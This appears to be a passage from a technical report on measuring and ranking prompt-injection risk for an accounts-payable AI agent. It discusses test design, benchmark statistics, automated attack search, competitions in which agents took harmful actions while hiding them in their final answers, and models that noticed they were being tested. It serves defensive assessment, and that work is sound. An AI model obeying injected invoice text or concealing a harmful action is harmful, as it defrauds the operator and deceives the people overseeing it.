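The wholesaler can list its agent's sources and actions from documents and credentials, but it has to run the agent repeatedly to learn how often hostile text succeeds. An agent that pays an attacker in one run out of twenty will pass a single test 95 percent of the time and twenty in a row about 36 percent of the time. An assessor needs 59 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing such a fault at least once.

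### Setting up the test

The assessor needs a copy of the wholesaler's systems that can't send real money. She then fixes the details before the first run, as in this plan for the invoice with new bank details in white text:

| Item | Entry for this test |
|---|---|
| Attacker's goal | Get his account number into the supplier's record or a scheduled payment |
| Attacker's access | Can send email from a supplier's address and read the replies, but can't see the agent's instructions or tools |
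| Version and settings | Dated model name, temperature, reasoning effort, standing instructions, tool descriptions and permissions |
| Cases | 60 hostile invoices with different wording, and 60 honest ones |
| Runs | Five per invoice, each starting from a fresh copy of the vendor record |
| Success | A program finds the attacker's account number in the database after the run |

The attacker's access can change the result considerably. Hofer and colleagues distinguish what the attacker knows about the model from what he knows about the task. He may have the model's weights or see only its replies, and he may know exactly what the agent will do or only the general kind of work. A rate measured for a well-informed attacker will usually be too high for a stranger who has only the accounts department's address.

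A model's settings also affect test results. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026), the networking company Cisco tested whether persistent users could talk chatbots into harmful answers. Attacks on xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast succeeded 88 percent of the time with reasoning switched off and roughly half as often with it on. Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* (2026) describes FrontierCyber, the security company Irregular's benchmark of models' hacking ability. Irregular stores a dated snapshot of the system versions, set-ups, checks and scoring rules with every evaluation. The wholesaler could keep a similar record in a text file.

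A program should check the database because other evidence of success is unreliable. Hofer and colleagues had a model, GPT-5-mini, judge attacks from the agent's first response, then compared its judgements with what had actually changed. Of the attacks the judge expected to succeed, only 52.3 percent did so against the small model Qwen3-4B and 29.4 percent against GPT-5. The agent's own reply can also hide a successful attack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which most scenarios required the agent both to take a harmful action and to give a final answer that concealed it. Entrants succeeded 8,648 times, and a tester who read only the final answers would have missed most of those successes.

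The test includes honest invoices because an agent that refers everything to a clerk would score perfectly on the hostile ones. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an agent behind PromptGuard, a detector that discards suspicious documents. Under one attack, the detector blocked most of the hostile text, but the agent finished only 16.19 percent of its real tasks.

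Each run needs a fresh vendor record because the agent may save a note in one run and read it in the next. After any change to the model, settings, instructions, tools or permissions, the assessor should repeat the whole test, because a short repeat will detect only large changes. At the usual 5 percent significance level, she needs about 80 independent runs of each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 20 to 40 percent, and about 2,300 for a rise from 1 to 2 percent.

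### How attempts add up

For ordinary work the wholesaler wants every run to succeed, which is what pass^k measures, but an attacker needs only one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. When the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

P(at least one success in k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attack attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 9.6 percent over 10 independent attempts and 63.4 percent over 100.

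Now suppose that an attack always works on one target in 100 and never works on the other 99. The average success rate is still 1 percent, but an attacker who picks a target at random has a 1 percent chance of success whether he attacks it once or 100 times. After one failure, he should move on to another target. A tester who reported only the average would give the same figure for both situations.

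Most measurements fall between them. If target i has its own success rate p_i, the chance of at least one success against a randomly chosen target is the average of 1 − (1 − p_i)^k over all targets. This is never higher than the simple formula gives for the average rate, and the more the targets differ, the lower it falls. Published results for three of Anthropic's models show the effect:

| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Measured success | Simple formula |
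|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |

The measurements come from benchmarks by the security firm Gray Swan. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the older ones, and Schneier (2026) quotes the others in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. For Opus 4.5, the formula predicts the results well at 10 attempts. At 100 attempts, it predicts almost certain success, but 37 percent of the series failed.

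*Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) shows how widely an attacker's success can vary between scenarios. In its baseline experiment, an attacking program attacked the open model gpt-oss-20b 50 times in each of 21 scenarios. It succeeded more than 70 percent of the time in seven scenarios and less than 20 percent in nine, including three in which it never succeeded. An average across all 21 would describe few of them well. The wholesaler should therefore report a rate for each kind of attack and each action, and examine the highest rates first.

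### Obeying hostile text and varying at random

A model with reproducible output can still mistake a supplier's instructions for its operator's, and a hostile invoice that works on it once will work every time.

Randomness makes it worthwhile for an attacker to resend a failed invoice, lets faults slip through short tests, and makes incidents hard to replay. If a malicious invoice succeeds in 1 percent of runs, an investigator who replays it 100 times has about a 37 percent chance of never seeing it succeed. She should therefore keep the exact context and output of the original run, because a failed replay does not show that the invoice was harmless. Dziemian and colleagues found that successful attacks often failed when rerun on the same model, although reruns against the Claude and GPT families succeeded at least half the time.

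In *Breaking agent backbones*, Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues also treat agents' nondeterminism as a complication for security modelling, along with the mix of new model weaknesses and conventional software risks.

An assessor can estimate how much of the variation in her results comes from randomness. She runs each attack several times, records its own success rate p_i, and calculates the overall rate p̄. Then

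share due to randomness = average of p_i(1 − p_i) / [p̄(1 − p̄)]

The share of variation due to randomness is zero if every attack either always works or never does, and 100 percent if all attacks have the same success rate. Shaikh and Montaruli ran their tests of poisoned tools twice, which allows a rough estimate of this share. Two runs of an attack with success rate p_i disagree with probability 2p_i(1 − p_i), and 6.5 percent of their results differed, so p_i(1 − p_i) averaged about 0.0325. Their overall success rate was 22.9 percent, which gives a total variance of 0.229 × 0.771, or about 0.177. Randomness therefore accounted for about 18 percent of the variation, and differences among the attacks, models and frameworks for the rest. The share for a single agent could well be higher, because these tests covered 18 models.

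In that experiment, at least, a tester would have learned more from trying a new attack than from repeating an old one. Likewise, an attacker who has failed once would do better to change the wording than to resend the same text.

### What a test with no successes can show

Suppose the assessor makes 300 independent runs and the attack never succeeds. If the true success rate were 1 percent, she would still see this result with probability 0.99^300, or 4.9 percent. To find the highest rate that remains plausible at the usual 95 percent confidence level, she solves

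(1 − p)^300 = 0.05

which gives p = 0.99 percent. For any large number of runs n, the answer is close to 3/n, so engineers call this the rule of three. To bring the limit down to 0.1 percent she would need about 3,000 clean runs.

The runs must also be independent, and repeated runs of the same invoice are not, as a sample of the invoices she might have written. A standard correction is

effective number of runs = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

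where m is the number of runs per invoice and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same invoice. If randomness accounts for 18 percent of the variation, ρ is 0.82. Thirty invoices with ten runs each are then worth about 36 independent runs, and the limit rises from 1 percent to about 8. Sixty invoices with five runs each, as in the wholesaler's plan, are worth about 70, which brings the limit down to roughly 4 percent for the same computing cost.

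The most encouraging recent result has a similar limit. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Anthropic found no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios when the product's additional safeguards were on. If those scenarios were a random sample of the attacks a company might meet, up to 2.3 percent of such attacks could still succeed. Because attackers choose what to send, the sample is not random and the real rate could be higher.

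The research nonprofit FAR.AI reports its clean results in a more useful form. It searched for universal jailbreaks, reusable prompts that make a model answer most of the harmful requests in a field such as chemical weapons. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), it found one for about $58 on Grok 4.5, but none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol after 1,500 attacks on each. FAR.AI gives the cost of breaking those two as "above $14,200", so the result includes the limit of its search. The wholesaler could similarly report "no success in 300 runs over 60 invoices" instead of "secure".

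### FrontierBreach

Among recent comparisons, PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, from November 2026, is one of the closest to business use. PromptArmor took tasks from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, and added hostile text based on attacks its researchers had studied. In one type of task the agent analyses a bond portfolio and recommends a trading strategy. The attackers' aims include stealing data and installing ransomware. The 22 models' results range from almost complete resistance to almost none:

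| Model | Attack success, with 95% margin | Equivalent count out of 210 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% ± 2.2 | 5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% ± 3.8 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% ± 4.2 | 21 |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% ± 4.0 | 192 |

The note under the leaderboard gives "k=5" without defining it, and the definition greatly affects what the rates mean. To the precision given, all 22 rates are multiples of 1/210. This fits 42 cases with five runs each, where the rate is the share of all runs in which the attack succeeded. It also fits 210 cases with five attempts each, where a case counts if any attempt succeeded. PromptArmor's statement that attacks succeeded in 34.9 percent of "test cases" across the first 21 models fits the second reading slightly better, but doesn't settle the question.

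If the rates are shares of single runs, an attack on Claude Opus 5 had a 10 percent chance of succeeding on each run. If they are shares of cases in which the attack succeeded at least once in five attempts, the chance per attempt could be as low as 2.1 percent. An assessor would have to ask PromptArmor which reading is correct before using the figures to calculate expected losses.

The reading also affects the margins. The usual formula for a 95 percent margin is

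margin = 1.96 × √[p(1 − p)/n]

With n = 210, this gives ±4.1 points for Claude Opus 5, close to the published 4.2, so PromptArmor seems to have treated about 200 results as independent. That is reasonable if the 210 results came from separate cases. If they came from only 42 cases run five times each, and each case tended to give the same result every time, the margin should be nearer ±9.

Even with the published margins, readers can't use the table to rank neighbouring models. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra differ by 2.4 points, and the margin on that difference is about 5.7 points. The gap between either of them and Grok 4.5 is far too large to be chance.

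PromptArmor ran every model at medium effort, so a company that uses a higher or lower setting may get a different rate. PromptArmor also sells AI security services and advertises the FrontierBreach benchmark as having the leading attack success rates on models from every provider, so it has a reason to choose attacks that work. The benchmark is therefore useful for finding weaknesses, but it is a poor estimate of how often an ordinary hostile email would succeed.

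### What developers report about their own models

Developers publish test results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. The card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, has some of the most detailed injection results. On Gray Swan's benchmark, an attacker allowed 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 percent of the time against Opus 5, compared with 16.5 percent against Meta's Muse Spark, the most resistant model from another developer, and 20.0 percent against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to thespacelab.tv's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), the test used 1,130 different attacks in 28 scenarios. Anthropic chose which results to publish, but the comparison is more credible because Gray Swan, not Anthropic, designed the benchmark.

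In the same card's browser test, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 3.7 percent of the time without the product's additional safeguards and never with them. A company that calls the model through its own harness doesn't automatically get those safeguards, so the 3.7 percent figure is more relevant to the wholesaler.

According to VentureBeat, Meta's LlamaFirewall guardrails cut attack success from 17.6 to 1.75 percent on AgentDojo, a public set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks. A company can't compare this result with one for Opus 5 alone, because Meta tested a filter around a model, on a public benchmark.

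According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, expressed suspicion that they were in a test more often than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic acknowledged that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. A model that recognises an artificial invoice might be more careful with it than with a real one. The wholesaler can reduce this risk by copying genuine invoices, including their usual errors and untidy email threads, and changing only the hostile part.

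### Attacks written by programs

Hofer and colleagues measured what an attacker can gain by automating the search for wording. Their more successful method, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), needs only the target's replies. One model writes several candidate texts, another scores the target's response to each from 1 to 10, and the program keeps the best candidates and has the first model revise them. The other method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), uses the target's weights to choose replacements for individual tokens, and usually produces nonsense strings around the attacker's request.

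One study tested 80 pairs of an honest task and an attacker's goal in AgentDojo, with four separate searches per pair and six runs of each resulting attack. Against Qwen3-4B, TAP succeeded in 45.2 percent of runs with reusable text, compared with 24.1 percent for GCG, which uses the model's weights. So access to the weights gave no advantage here, and replacing tokens at random worked about as well as using the weights.

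GPT-5 was much more resistant. TAP attacks tailored to a single task succeeded in 4.5 percent of runs, and reusable ones in 4.7 percent. But the tailored attacks worked at least once against about 14 percent of the task pairs, and the reusable ones against 30 percent. The simple formula, which assumes that every pair is equally vulnerable and that the 24 runs are independent, would have put both figures at more than two thirds.

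The attacker's model made a surprisingly large difference. When GPT-5-mini replaced GPT-5 as the writer of the reusable attacks, success against GPT-5 dropped from 4.7 to 0.4 percent. A measured rate therefore describes a pairing of attacker and target. GPT-5 is now more than a year old. Criminals can rent models that write better attacks than the one in this experiment, and companies can rent more resistant targets, so the old percentages are a poor guide to how either would perform now.

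The reusable attacks also had limits. The ones against GPT-5 never worked on travel tasks, which the researchers had left out of the search, and GCG attacks built on small open models succeeded against GPT-5 less than 1 percent of the time. An attacker who can't query the wholesaler's model, or one like it, is at a real disadvantage. But the wholesaler rents its model from a public provider, so an attacker can rent it too.

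### Public competitions

People are also good at finding attacks, especially when there is prize money. In March and April 2025, Gray Swan ran a competition with a prize fund of $171,800. The UK AI Security Institute sponsored it and helped to judge. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts to attack 22 models in 44 scenarios. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, with at least one success against every model. Indirect injections, which arrive in content from third parties, succeeded 27.1 percent of the time, compared with 5.7 percent for direct requests.

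The models in that contest are now outdated. Dziemian and colleagues describe its successor, in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 newer models. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even so, participants broke Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all of them. They could see the agent's previous conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, which is more than a criminal would normally know. But unlike a criminal, they could not continue an attack over several messages.

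### Why the rates don't belong in one ranking

Claude Opus 5 alone has at least five published rates:

| Test | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, one attempt | 0.2% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, within 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Anthropic's browser test, model without added safeguards | 3.7% |
| Anthropic's browser test, with added safeguards | 0 in 129 scenarios |
| FrontierBreach, k=5, medium effort | 10.0% |

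The model is the same throughout, so the differences come from the attacks, the tasks, the safeguards and the way of counting. A company that compared one vendor's 2 percent with another's 10 percent could easily choose the worse product.

The choice of denominator can change an attack success rate several times over. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, participants tried an attack privately before deciding whether to submit it for judging. Dividing the 8,648 successes by all attempts gives 3.2 percent, but dividing them by the 67,634 submissions gives 12.8 percent. The choice of attacks matters even more. About 3.4 percent of attempts succeeded in the 2025 competition, but when the organisers collected 4,700 of the best attacks into a benchmark, a single query broke most models in 20 to 60 percent of the scenarios.

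No conversion factor can correct for this, because the order of two models sometimes reverses from one test to another. On Gray Swan's benchmark, Opus 5 was more resistant than Claude Sonnet 5, with an attack success rate of 2.0 percent against 5.9. In the browser test without added safeguards, Sonnet 5 did better, at 0.93 percent against 3.7. Cisco found similar reversals when it compared single prompts with longer conversations. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did relatively badly on single prompts but had the lowest attack success rate of all 15 models, about 8 percent, when the attacker could continue the conversation.

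Some tests measure resistance to jailbreaks rather than injection. GPT-5.6 Sol had a perfect record in FAR.AI's search for jailbreaks but a rate of 33.3 percent in FrontierBreach. A jailbreak is an attempt to get something the developer has forbidden, such as instructions for a weapon, whereas an injection can be a request for an ordinary action, such as sending an email, that is harmful only because of who wants it.

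One test's attacks may also be much harsher than another's. *ENT-IPI Bench* (Cohen and Simon Segal, 2026), a study for the security company Alice, tested eight models as business agents in 147 hostile scenarios, and every frontier model failed in most of them. Opus 5's 0.2 percent comes from the same summer. Both results can be correct, but they don't estimate the risk to the accounts department's mailbox. A company can reasonably compare models within one test, at the same settings and allowing for the margins of error, and then test its own agent.

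### Why old attacks flatter new models

Newer models usually resist more of a fixed set of attacks, even if attackers find them no harder to deceive. One reason is that researchers collected the attacks by searching for weaknesses in older models. Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 successful attacks from their competition and tried them on 15 models. 45 percent of the attacks worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 percent on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro may well be more resistant, but the set included attacks that entrants had developed on Gemini 2.5 Pro and kept because they worked, while nobody had searched for weaknesses in Gemini 3 Pro.

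A strong model's test results depend heavily on which model the attacks were collected on. None of the attacks collected on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. The 44 attacks collected on Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44 and 81 percent of the time. A benchmark made up mostly of attacks collected on weak models will therefore make a strong model look almost immune.

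Developers may also train their models on the attacks. Dziemian and colleagues gave each participating laboratory the attacks on its own models so that it could improve those models. This is a sensible use of the data, but a later model may score well on the same attacks only because it has learned to recognise them.

Searching for new attacks tests a model harder than replaying a fixed set. Researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology trained small models to resist injection. Help Net Security reports that ready-made attacks on AgentDojo then succeeded less than half a percent of the time on average, while attackers who rewrote their text about 250 times succeeded on up to 10 percent of 40 tasks. The researchers had chosen those 40 because simple attacks worked on them before the training, so comparing the two figures doesn't isolate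 the effect of rewriting. Attackers can also tailor their search to a particular defence, which makes a fixed set even less informative.

Adding more attacks doesn't necessarily help if they are all alike. In the same research, one attack program produced 7,132 working attacks and another 4,282. New attacks succeeded against a model trained on the larger collection in up to 19 of 40 tasks, and against one trained on the smaller in up to 11. The difference is barely larger than chance would explain in so small a test, but the pattern recurred in three of four set-ups. The researchers suggest that the programs kept rewording a few tricks. The wholesaler should therefore count the techniques in its test as well as the invoices. If it tested sixty versions of a false notice about new bank details, it would learn almost nothing about how the component handles an invoice stating that a clerk has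 already approved the payment.

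## Ranking the risks with incomplete incident records

Testing gives the wholesaler an estimate of how often a hostile invoice succeeds. To decide which weakness to fix first, it also needs to know how many hostile invoices will arrive, how often the agent will make mistakes without being attacked, and what each event would cost. Companies usually take such figures from records of past incidents, but for language models those records are new and incomplete.

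### How OWASP built its 2026 list

In August, OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its *Top 10 for LLM Applications*. It covers models used as software components, while OWASP's separate list for agents covers models that act through tools. The accounts-payable agent falls under both.

Earlier editions relied entirely on the judgement of practitioners. For the 2026 edition, according to the software security company ReversingLabs, the project also collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. Automatic classifiers found 6,639 with enough detail to sort. The incidents account for a quarter of the ranking, and the practitioners' vote accounts for the rest. The project's leaders said the list is a consensus product and that one noisy year of incidents shouldn't override the vote.

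| 2026 rank | Risk | 2025 rank | Example at the wholesaler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | An invoice makes the agent break its instructions on bank details |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | The agent tells one supplier another's prices |
| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | The agent can read every mailbox in the company |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | An email tool copies messages to its publisher |
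| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | One supplier's old invoices skew a model trained on them |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | The agent and a supplier's mailer answer each other all weekend |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | The agent promises payment in 14 days instead of 30 |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7 (as system prompt leakage) | A supplier learns the agent's approval limits |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | A planted file appears in searches of stored documents |
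| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | A database runs a harmful query that a model wrote |

Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection came first in the practitioners' vote but would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. Misinformation ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top by incidents, the widest gap on the list, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's detailed summary.

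A weighted average of the two rankings would not have put injection first. Injection ranked first in the vote and eleventh at best in the incidents, so its average would be at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Invicti describes sensitive information disclosure as the one risk on which votes and incidents fully agreed. If that means it ranked second in both, its average would be 2, and it would top the list. OWASP presumably combined scores instead of ranks, or adjusted the result by judgement. Either could be reasonable, but injection's first place comes from the practitioners' votes rather than the incidents.

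The ranking also depends on the weights. If the vote and the incidents counted equally, injection's average rank would be 6 or worse. Misinformation, which came roughly tenth in the vote and second in the incidents, would also average about 6.

### Why the injection count might be low

OWASP says that fewer clear cases of injection reach a public database because security teams work hard to stop injection attacks. Invicti goes further and concludes from the low count that the defences are working.

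Strong defences probably prevent some incidents, but the count can't show how many. If a low count is treated as a sign of good defences and a high count as a sign of danger, injection stays at the top whatever the count is. The project's founder, Steve Wilson, also told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them, which fits poorly with OWASP's explanation. In tests, some well-known models still follow hostile text in more than 40 percent of runs. The explanation would apply to companies that use those models only if they had good protection elsewhere.

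Many successful attacks may never receive a CVE, the public identifier for a flaw in a particular product. If an attacker uses a false invoice to defraud a wholesaler through an agent that the wholesaler configured itself, there may be no product for a vendor to repair. Vendors may also deny that a weakness is a flaw, as several makers of agent frameworks did with poisoned tool descriptions.

Victims may also fail to recognise an injection. Attacks and errors can look alike in the payment log, so a company that doesn't keep the agent's context would probably record an attack as an error.

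Criminals may seldom use prompt injection because they have easier methods. One thief used Drift's stored tokens to take data from hundreds of companies without manipulating a model, and criminals can still trick some clerks with false bank details.

A simple model shows why the public count can't separate these explanations:

public records = attempts × share that succeed × share recognised × share published

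With invented figures, each explanation can produce the same ten records:

| Explanation | Attempts | Succeed | Recognised | Published | Successful attacks | Public records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong defences | 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 50% | 20% | 100 | 10 |
| No public record | 100,000 | 5% | 50% | 0.4% | 5,000 | 10 |
| Unrecognised cause | 100,000 | 5% | 1% | 20% | 5,000 | 10 |
| Cheaper methods | 2,000 | 5% | 50% | 20% | 100 | 10 |

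Researchers could use decoy agents to estimate the number of attempted attacks. The decoys would have real-looking mailboxes, no added defences and no access to money. Few attacks on the decoys would suggest that criminals prefer other methods. If the decoys attracted many attacks and working agents' filters blocked nearly all of the same attacks, strong defences would be the better explanation.

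Investigators could find unrecognised cases by randomly sampling payments that companies had recorded as errors and searching the stored context for hostile text. Insurance claims and confidential reports to vendors could reveal cases that victims understood but never published. Each source has gaps, and a company without insurance makes no claim, for example, but the sources would miss different cases.

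Serious attacks are scarce on public web pages, which suggests that criminals seldom use prompt injection there, but this is weak evidence about how often they use it in email.

### What the databases count

A vulnerability database records flaws, including those that nobody has exploited. EchoLeak can therefore count as one record despite having no known victims, and a theft from hundreds of companies may also count as only one. A chatbot's false statement is much easier to report than an injection, because the customer can see it and keep a copy. This difference would raise misinformation in the ranking and lower injection even if both did the same amount of harm.

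OWASP defines misinformation broadly. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the definition includes incorrect, incomplete, unsupported or misleading output that is credible enough to influence a person, a workflow or an agent. More records fit a broad category than a narrow one, so misinformation's rank depends partly on how OWASP defined it.

A public dataset, *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, shows how much the choice of sources can affect a count. It contains 7,725 records, close to OWASP's total, but its documentation doesn't show that OWASP used it. It counts real attacks, published vulnerabilities and researchers' demonstrations as incidents. It also includes one entry for each probe in garak, a program that scans models for weaknesses. Adding a scanner with 50 injection probes could therefore add 50 incidents even if no one had been attacked. The dataset collects vulnerabilities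 through a search for 56 keywords, so it can omit those described in other terms.

The dataset labels records by how carefully someone has checked them, which lets a researcher exclude the weakest. Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* separates demonstrations from cases in which someone suffered harm. A list that mixes the two still shows which weaknesses exist, so Enkrypt AI goes too far in arguing that "the counts mean nothing" in such a list. But a mixed list is a poor guide to how often companies lose money through those weaknesses.

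Automatic classification can distort the count further. MIT uses a language model to sort reports from the AI Incident Database, and says the model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. It also warns of remaining misclassifications and of bias from voluntary reporting. Even if the model always agreed with the experts, they would all choose the same wrong category when a report omits the cause.

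EchoLeak could reasonably count as prompt injection, information disclosure or improper output handling. Suppose 600 of OWASP's 6,639 records began with an injection, and the classifier filed 40 percent of them under disclosure because the reports mainly described stolen data. The injection count would fall to 360 and the disclosure count would rise by 240, changing the difference between the two counts by 480. Collecting more records would not correct this, because the classifier would misfile new ones in the same way.

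The 1,075 records that OWASP's classifiers couldn't sort may also contain a disproportionate number of injections, because people can notice a leaked file without investigating but have to investigate to find the sentence that made an agent leak it. OWASP could test for both problems by having people investigate a random sample of records, including the unsorted ones, and publishing how often the classifiers were wrong in each category.

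### The AIRQ review of 100 agents

A review of products might seem to avoid the problem of missing incidents. Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov (2026), in *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security*, scored 100 agents on how easily an attacker could compromise them, how much damage could follow and how good their defences were. The review, known as AIRQ, divides the agents into four groups:

| Group | Attack surface (1–10) | Defences (0–15) | Share of agents |
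|---|---|---|---|
| Fortified Leaders | 5 or more | 7 or more | 11% |
| Tight Operators | Under 5 | 7 or more | 33% |
| Exposed Giants | 5 or more | Under 7 | 40% |
| Humble Providers | Under 5 | Under 7 | 16% |

In the review, 44 percent of the agents met the threshold for defences. The reviewers did not send any agent a document to see what it would do, and Adversa AI, the security company that leads the project, states that the review is not a penetration test or a hands-on audit. Two articles soon presented the 11 percent figure as a pass rate anyway. Help Net Security titled its article *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026), and the headline of Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026) claims that only 11 percent survive a single hostile document.

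The scores come from public documents. Adversa AI's *AIRQ Introduction* explains that a series of AI models collects the evidence, scores each agent in its default configuration and checks the result. People then review anything the models flag and approve the final scores. The review's claim that one hostile document can compromise almost any agent is therefore inferred from what the agents can read and do, not from a measured success rate.

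The defence score depends heavily on what a vendor publishes. It is the sum of scores for five kinds of control, each worth up to three points, but a control that reviewers can only infer from an agent's design earns at most one. An agent with five excellent but undocumented controls would therefore get at most 5 out of 15 and miss the threshold of 7. This rule is sensible for a buyer who wants proof, but a low score may reflect a lack of published evidence rather than weak controls.

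Published research also affects the attack-surface score. Suppose a well-defended agent has an attack surface of 4.8, and researchers then publish a serious flaw in how it handles outside data. The penalty can add 0.56 points, which takes the agent past 5. It then moves from Tight Operators to Fortified Leaders, the group Adversa AI calls "aspirational", even though nothing about the agent has improved.

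The single AIRQ score is even less suitable for ranking risks:

score = B × (A × D/7 + 5) / (A + 5)

Here A is the attack surface, B the possible damage and D the defences. When D is 7, the formula reduces to B, so two agents with the same attack surface but possible damage of 2 and 8 score 2 and 8. Adversa AI suggests labelling a score below 3 "critical risk" and one of 6 or more "minimal risk", so the agent that could do four times the damage gets the safer label. The designers wanted to reward capability that comes with adequate defences. A company that wants to limit its losses needs almost the opposite measure, because under this formula removing an unnecessary permission could lower its agent's score.

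The review is more useful as a list of questions about a product's inputs, permissions and default settings. Neelou and colleagues also report that confirmed attacks mostly involved connectors, software packages and the platforms beneath agents, while most attacks that began with injection were carried out in laboratories. This agrees with OWASP's low count for injection, but the two findings aren't independent, because both depend on what victims and researchers make public. Neelou and colleagues advise buyers to treat an agent with no recorded incidents as unexamined.

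### Ranking the wholesaler's risks by cost

The wholesaler can rank the risks itself by expected yearly loss. Suppose it expects 200 hostile invoices a year. The agent obeys 2 percent of them, a clerk misses 20 percent of the resulting payments, and each missed payment costs £40,000. The agent also handles 50,000 honest invoices and makes an error on 0.2 percent of them, which costs £400 on average.

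| Risk | Calculation | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 200 × 2% × 20% × £40,000 | £32,000 |
| Errors | 50,000 × 0.2% × £400 | £40,000 |

On these figures, the wholesaler should deal with errors first. Now suppose one successful attack in 20 diverts £2 million instead, perhaps because it changes the largest supplier's bank details just before a quarterly payment. The average loss per missed payment rises to 0.95 × £40,000 + 0.05 × £2,000,000 = £138,000. With 0.8 missed payments a year, the expected annual loss from attacks becomes £110,400, nearly three times the loss from errors.

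A count of incidents would not have shown this, because in both versions the wholesaler has 100 costly errors and 0.8 successful attacks a year, a ratio of 125 to 1. Misinformation may occur far more often than injection, as OWASP's incident data suggest, and injection may still cost some companies more.

The wholesaler's own accounts could also mislead it. A £2 million loss would occur about once in 25 years, so if attacks are independent, five years of records have an 82 percent chance of containing none. In that case, recorded losses from attacks would average about £30,400 a year, and errors would rank as the larger risk. Attacks cost more than errors if more than about one successful attack in 200 causes a £2 million loss, but at 0.8 successful attacks a year, the wholesaler would need 250 years to observe 200 of them.

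Other inputs can also reverse the ranking. Published attack success rates for Claude Opus 5 range from 0.2 to 10 percent, depending on the test. Even without any £2 million losses, the calculation gives attack losses of £3,200 at the lowest rate and £160,000 at the highest. It also assumes that a clerk is as likely to miss a £2 million payment as a £40,000 one. If she missed only 1 percent of the £2 million payments, the expected attack loss would be £34,400 and errors would again rank first.

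The assessor should therefore report a range for each risk and say which assumption would change the order. She should also list the largest single loss separately, because a £2 million loss once in 25 years has the same annual average as an £80,000 loss every year, but only the £2 million loss might bankrupt the wholesaler. She can work out the largest loss without incident records, because it depends on the largest payment the agent can release and how many payments it can release before someone notices. She can get both from the payment system's settings and the clerk's review schedule.

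## Reducing exposure and limiting damage

Once the wholesaler has ranked its risks, it can reduce what the agent can read and do, check the agent's actions, or make the agent's mistakes easier to undo. It should start by reducing what the agent can read and do, because a tool the agent doesn't have needs no filter or approval step.

### Ordinary software, fewer sources and fewer tools

Most invoices match a purchase order and a delivery record, and a fixed workflow can pay these without letting hostile text influence which action is taken. Building the workflow takes the wholesaler programming time, and it protects only the invoices it handles. If every mismatched invoice goes to the agent, an attacker will send one that doesn't match. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest that companies also consider reducing or eliminating low-value processes instead of handing them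 to agents. The wholesaler could ask its largest suppliers to enter invoices in a web form, which would leave no PDF for a model to read.

Removing a source or a tool closes every path through it. The agent opens web pages only to check suppliers' details. If a clerk did this instead, four of the 16 outsider paths would disappear, though this would take some of her time. Removal fails if the same thing can still be done another way. In EchoLeak, Copilot had no tool for sending data, but data could still leave through the browser's requests for images.

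### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

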